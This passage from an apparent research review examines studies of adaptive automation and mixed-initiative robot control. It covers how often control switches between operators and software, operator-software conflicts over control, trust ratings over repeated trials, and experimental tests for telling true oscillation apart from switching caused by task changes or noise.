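
In their second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let the operator decide when to automate the tracking task. Pressing the space bar automated it for 10 seconds, and then manual control returned. Most people spent only about 7% of the time in automatic mode, which is about six presses, or 12 changes of mode, in a 15-minute trial.

People who switched more often tracked much less accurately. The number of switches accounted for 69% of the variation in tracking error and 29% of the variation in reported workload. Switching may not have caused the errors, because Bailey and colleagues had told participants to use automation when their performance was slipping, which gave people who found tracking difficult more reason to press the key. The researchers also appear to have analyzed three trials from each of 18 people as 54 separate observations,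 which makes the relationship look more certain than it is.

The yoked participants, who went through the same mode changes but could not choose them, rated their workload at 60.5 out of 100, compared with 73.5 for those who could switch modes themselves. They also managed fuel more accurately. Deciding when to switch therefore seems to have been more of a burden than the switching itself. The analysis of switching frequency left out the yoked group. If they had also tracked worse when they received more switches, the case that switching does harm would be stronger.

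Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, compared task reallocations made by the operator with those made by software in response to performance. Participants kept the water in two reservoirs between set limits while resetting gauges and responding to a coloured bar. The software could take over the gauges if a reservoir went past its limits. Under some rules, it could also do so if the participant responded slowly or missed too many gauge readings.

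In the first experiment, with 17 people, Montgomery counted mode errors, in which participants tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. These errors occurred on 1.4% of automated display updates when participants turned the automation on and off themselves, 6.1% when the software turned it on and participants turned it off, and 9.4% when the software did both.

In the second experiment, 18 participants changed modes themselves, in either direction, when they heard a tone. Mode errors were no more common than when the software only turned the automation on. Montgomery suggests that taking part in the change helped people remember which mode they were in. If so, a robot that switches by itself could confuse its operator even if it switches at the right moments.

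Montgomery also tested a rule that automated the gauges only after performance had stayed past its limit for two display updates in a row. People scored more points under this rule than under one that acted at once (1,577 compared with 1,377) and spent less time in automatic mode. But they earned no points for gauges that the computer reset, and after Montgomery corrected for this, the difference in scores was no longer significant.

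The rule in which the software made both mode changes used the same performance limits in each direction. It had no hysteresis band, so it could have caused chattering. Montgomery did not report how often the mode changed, but said rapid cycling might explain some of the results and called for studies of it.

Lagu's Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, came closer to testing stability directly. Lagu compared two triggers, performance and heart rate, and two responses, handing over a function completely or changing it partially. In the first experiment, adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but combining the heart-rate trigger with partial changes led to about 114% more errors than the other combinations. A trigger that works with one kind of response may therefore work badly with another.

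The second experiment tracked the level of automation over time, and Lagu found no strong evidence that it settled within 30 minutes. The system may have been oscillating, but the level might also have been drifting slowly towards a steady value or following changes in the person's performance or heart rate. Half an hour may be too short to tell, even with triggers that can change much faster than trust.

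### Robots that share the right to switch

Chiou and colleagues report the most detailed switch counts for a mobile robot. They compared control by the operator with mixed-initiative control, in which the operator and the software could each change the mode at any time. In manual mode the operator drove with a joypad, and in autonomous mode the robot drove to a destination the operator clicked on.

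Their software measured the robot's progress towards its destination by comparing its forward speed with the speed an ideal planner would choose and smoothing the difference over time. If the shortfall was too large, the software switched control from the operator to the robot, or from the robot to the operator. The first version used a single threshold, and in a pilot study it switched too often to be practical. The final version used fuzzy logic, which grades a shortfall as small, medium or large with overlapping boundaries. It also did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the operator was probably trying to get out of a tight space.

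In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. Sensor noise disrupted the robot's autonomous navigation in one area, and in another the operator had to stop and compare pictures of rotated objects. Participants completed one trial under mixed-initiative control and one in which only the software could switch modes. Chiou and colleagues compared these with trials the same people had completed seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch modes.

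In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search part of a university building for stuffed animals that stood for disaster victims and signs that marked hazards. The time between switches in the table is the average completion time divided by the average number of switches.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Switches per trial | Switches made by software | Time between switches | Completion time |
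|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator | 10.4 | None | 40 seconds | 419 seconds |
| Simulated robot | Operator and software | 13.6 | 1.3 | 28 seconds | 374 seconds |
| Simulated robot | Software | 3.1 | 3.1 | 125 seconds | 392 seconds |
| Real robot | Operator | 9.1 | None | 36 seconds | 328 seconds |
| Real robot | Operator and software | 15.1 | 3.4 | 23 seconds | 350 seconds |

In the simulation, the mode changed least often when only the software could switch. The robot passed through both difficult areas on the way out and again on the way back. Manual control suited the noisy area and autonomy suited the area with the picture task, so even a perfect rule would have needed at least two switches. The software averaged 3.1, close to that minimum. People switched three or four times as often, but the number of switches showed no relationship with how well they did.

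Much of the extra switching seems to have been personal habit. People who switched modes often when only they could switch also did so often under mixed-initiative control seven months later (a correlation of 0.85). Chiou and colleagues suggest that personality played a part. A high switch count may therefore reflect the operator more than the stability of the loop.

The faster times and lower workload with the software are less certain, because everyone had already driven the same course in the earlier study and practice could explain some of the improvement. When Chiou and colleagues varied the order of the conditions in the real-robot experiment, mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly in speed from operator switching or purely manual driving.

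### The struggle for control

With the real robot, adding the software raised the average number of switches from 9.1 to 15.1. The software made 3.4 of these switches and the operators made 11.7, which is 2.6 more than they made when the software could not intervene. This is consistent with operators reversing most of the software's decisions.

Chiou and colleagues describe how operators and the software came into conflict over control. An operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it while the software still treated the middle of the room as the destination. The software measured poor progress and switched to autonomy, and the operator took control back to finish looking. Others had the same problem when steering through a gap narrowed by a box that was not on the map. Participants said they generally trusted the software because some of its switches had made sense, but they also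 found it intrusive. People who trust a system can evidently still override it when they disagree with a particular decision.

After each switch, the software restarted its smoothed measurement and could not switch again for a couple of seconds. This delay did not prevent the conflict, which Chiou and colleagues think developed over several seconds or more. A longer delay would have made switches less frequent but would not have resolved the disagreement about the destination. Chiou and colleagues recommend software that can recognise what the operator is trying to do, or that negotiates a handover before making it.

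The effect of frequent switching on performance is uncertain. Trials in which the software switched modes more often took longer (a correlation of 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have intervened more often with people who were already slow.

This repeated exchange of control is the clearest report here of a real robot and its operator triggering each other's mode changes. It could have been a true oscillation, because each side's action provoked the other's, but the published totals do not show whether the exchanges had a regular period or how long they lasted. The conflict could also end once the operator finished looking and continued towards the destination, because nothing would then trigger the software to intervene.

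The same rule could cause a more persistent cycle if neither the operator nor the autonomous controller could move the robot. The software switches control when progress is poor, on the assumption that the other one can do better. If the robot were wedged against an obstacle and the operator did not reverse, progress would stay poor in both modes and the software would keep switching. Chiou and colleagues did not test this case.

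### Trust over repeated trials

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment that measured trust as well as switching. Reviewing earlier work, the researchers found two studies of trust in robots whose operators could change the mode, and none in which the robot could also change it.

Twenty people drove a simulated robot to a victim and back five times. In one group of ten, only the operator could switch modes, while in the other the software could switch them too. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 5 their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other.

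| Rating | Mixed-initiative, first trial | Mixed-initiative, fifth trial | Operator only, first trial | Operator only, fifth trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.60 | 4.90 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Trust in oneself | 3.75 | 4.50 | 4.15 | 4.70 |
| Shared understanding | 4.15 | 4.80 | 4.25 | 4.70 |

All three ratings rose significantly in the mixed-initiative group. They also rose in the other group, but not significantly, though with ten people in each group this does not show that the groups really differed. People in the mixed-initiative group who felt that they and the robot understood each other better also switched less often (correlation −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). The total number of switches fell over the five trials.

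That fall counts against a self-sustaining cycle in this system, since a limit cycle would not fade as people repeated the same task. It fits better with people learning when a switch was worthwhile. Average trust in the robot dipped in the fourth trial and then rose to its highest level in the fifth, but a single dip and recovery is not evidence of oscillation. Three people gave lower ratings in the fourth trial, which Chiou and colleagues attributed to a few chance bad experiences.

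Trust in the robot was not significantly related to how often people switched modes or how long they used autonomy. We would expect a relationship if trust controlled the mode as directly as it does in the two-mode model. But the test was weak, because nearly everyone trusted the robot, and participants left it in autonomous mode for more than three quarters of the time on average. The questions also did not separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its decisions to switch. An operator who trusts the driving but not the switching might let the robot drive for long periods and still reverse its attempts to take control.

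### Robots that act on estimated trust

None of these experiments used software that chose the mode from an estimate of trust. Xu and Dudek's trust-seeking drone did form a feedback loop, because it changed its driving style in response to trust and those changes could in turn alter trust. But only the operator decided who had control, so the experiment could not show whether software that switches modes based on estimated trust would chatter.

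The other trust-based systems described earlier also leave this question open. Akash and colleagues' software changed only how much information the robot showed. Saeidi and Wang, and Li and Zhang, judged their systems mainly by results such as task performance, workload and the number of commands, not by how control changed over time.

No experiment described here has measured oscillation in a loop that switches control between robot and operator according to estimated trust, so there is no measured period, amplitude or stability limit to compare with the models. The lack of reported oscillation is only weak evidence that such loops are stable, because researchers who compare average scores could easily miss oscillation.

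### How to recognise a true oscillation

Frequent or regular switching is not enough to prove that a loop is unstable. A robot that alternates between open corridors and cluttered rooms may need a different mode in each, and its operator would be right to switch every time. The most regular switching in these experiments came from the timer used by Scallen and colleagues, which had no feedback.

A better test first keeps the task, the terrain and the robot's reliability constant. If the mode keeps changing, the task is no longer a likely cause, but random errors in the trust estimate and the operator's habits still are. The experimenter can then add a known delay to the estimate or change the width of the hysteresis band, and the switching should respond differently depending on its cause.

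| Cause of switching | Constant conditions | Longer delay | Wider band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the task | Switching stops | Each switch comes later, with the same spacing | Small changes no longer cause a switch |
| Random errors in the estimate | Switching continues irregularly | Little effect on the rate | The rate falls very steeply |
| Feedback through trust | Switching continues with a steady period | The period gets longer | The period gets longer, or the cycle stops |

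The models predict how much the period should change when the delay or the band changes. In the earlier illustrative example, a band of 0.10 and a delay of five minutes gave a period of 37.5 minutes. Increasing only the delay, to six minutes, should lengthen the period to 42 minutes, and widening only the band, to 0.12, should lengthen it to 40.5 minutes. An experiment that found changes of about the predicted size would be much stronger evidence of feedback than any count of switches.

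Widening the band also helps to show whether feedback or noise is causing the switches. If a feedback cycle is the cause, doubling the band halves the number of switches, assuming no delay and constant rates. If independent random errors are the cause, widening the band from two to four standard deviations cuts false switches to about a seventh.

Another check is to keep the robot in one mode, where that is safe, and record when the software would have switched. Random errors would still push the trust estimate back and forth across the thresholds, but a feedback cycle would stop because trust would settle at the level that mode supports. Reversing the switching rule, as in the EEG experiments, is less suitable for trust. It could give control to a robot the operator distrusts, and in the two-mode model it can cause cycling in a loop that would otherwise settle.

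Experiments would also have to last long enough to show several cycles. Five cycles of 37.5 minutes take more than three hours, whereas the trials by Scallen, Freeman, Bailey and Chiou lasted between about five and 16 minutes. Researchers could begin with tasks on which trust changes quickly. For the drone operator in the earlier example, whose trust changed much faster, a one-minute delay gave a period of 5.5 minutes, so five cycles would fit in half an hour.

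Finally, they would need to publish the time of every switch, who made it and the trust estimate at that moment. Most of the experiments in this section count or compare switches, though Montgomery's experiments and Rusnock's simulations of switching rules do not. A total leaves out the timing. Fifteen switches in six minutes could be evenly spaced, clustered in three brief struggles for control, or sensible responses to 15 changes in the task.
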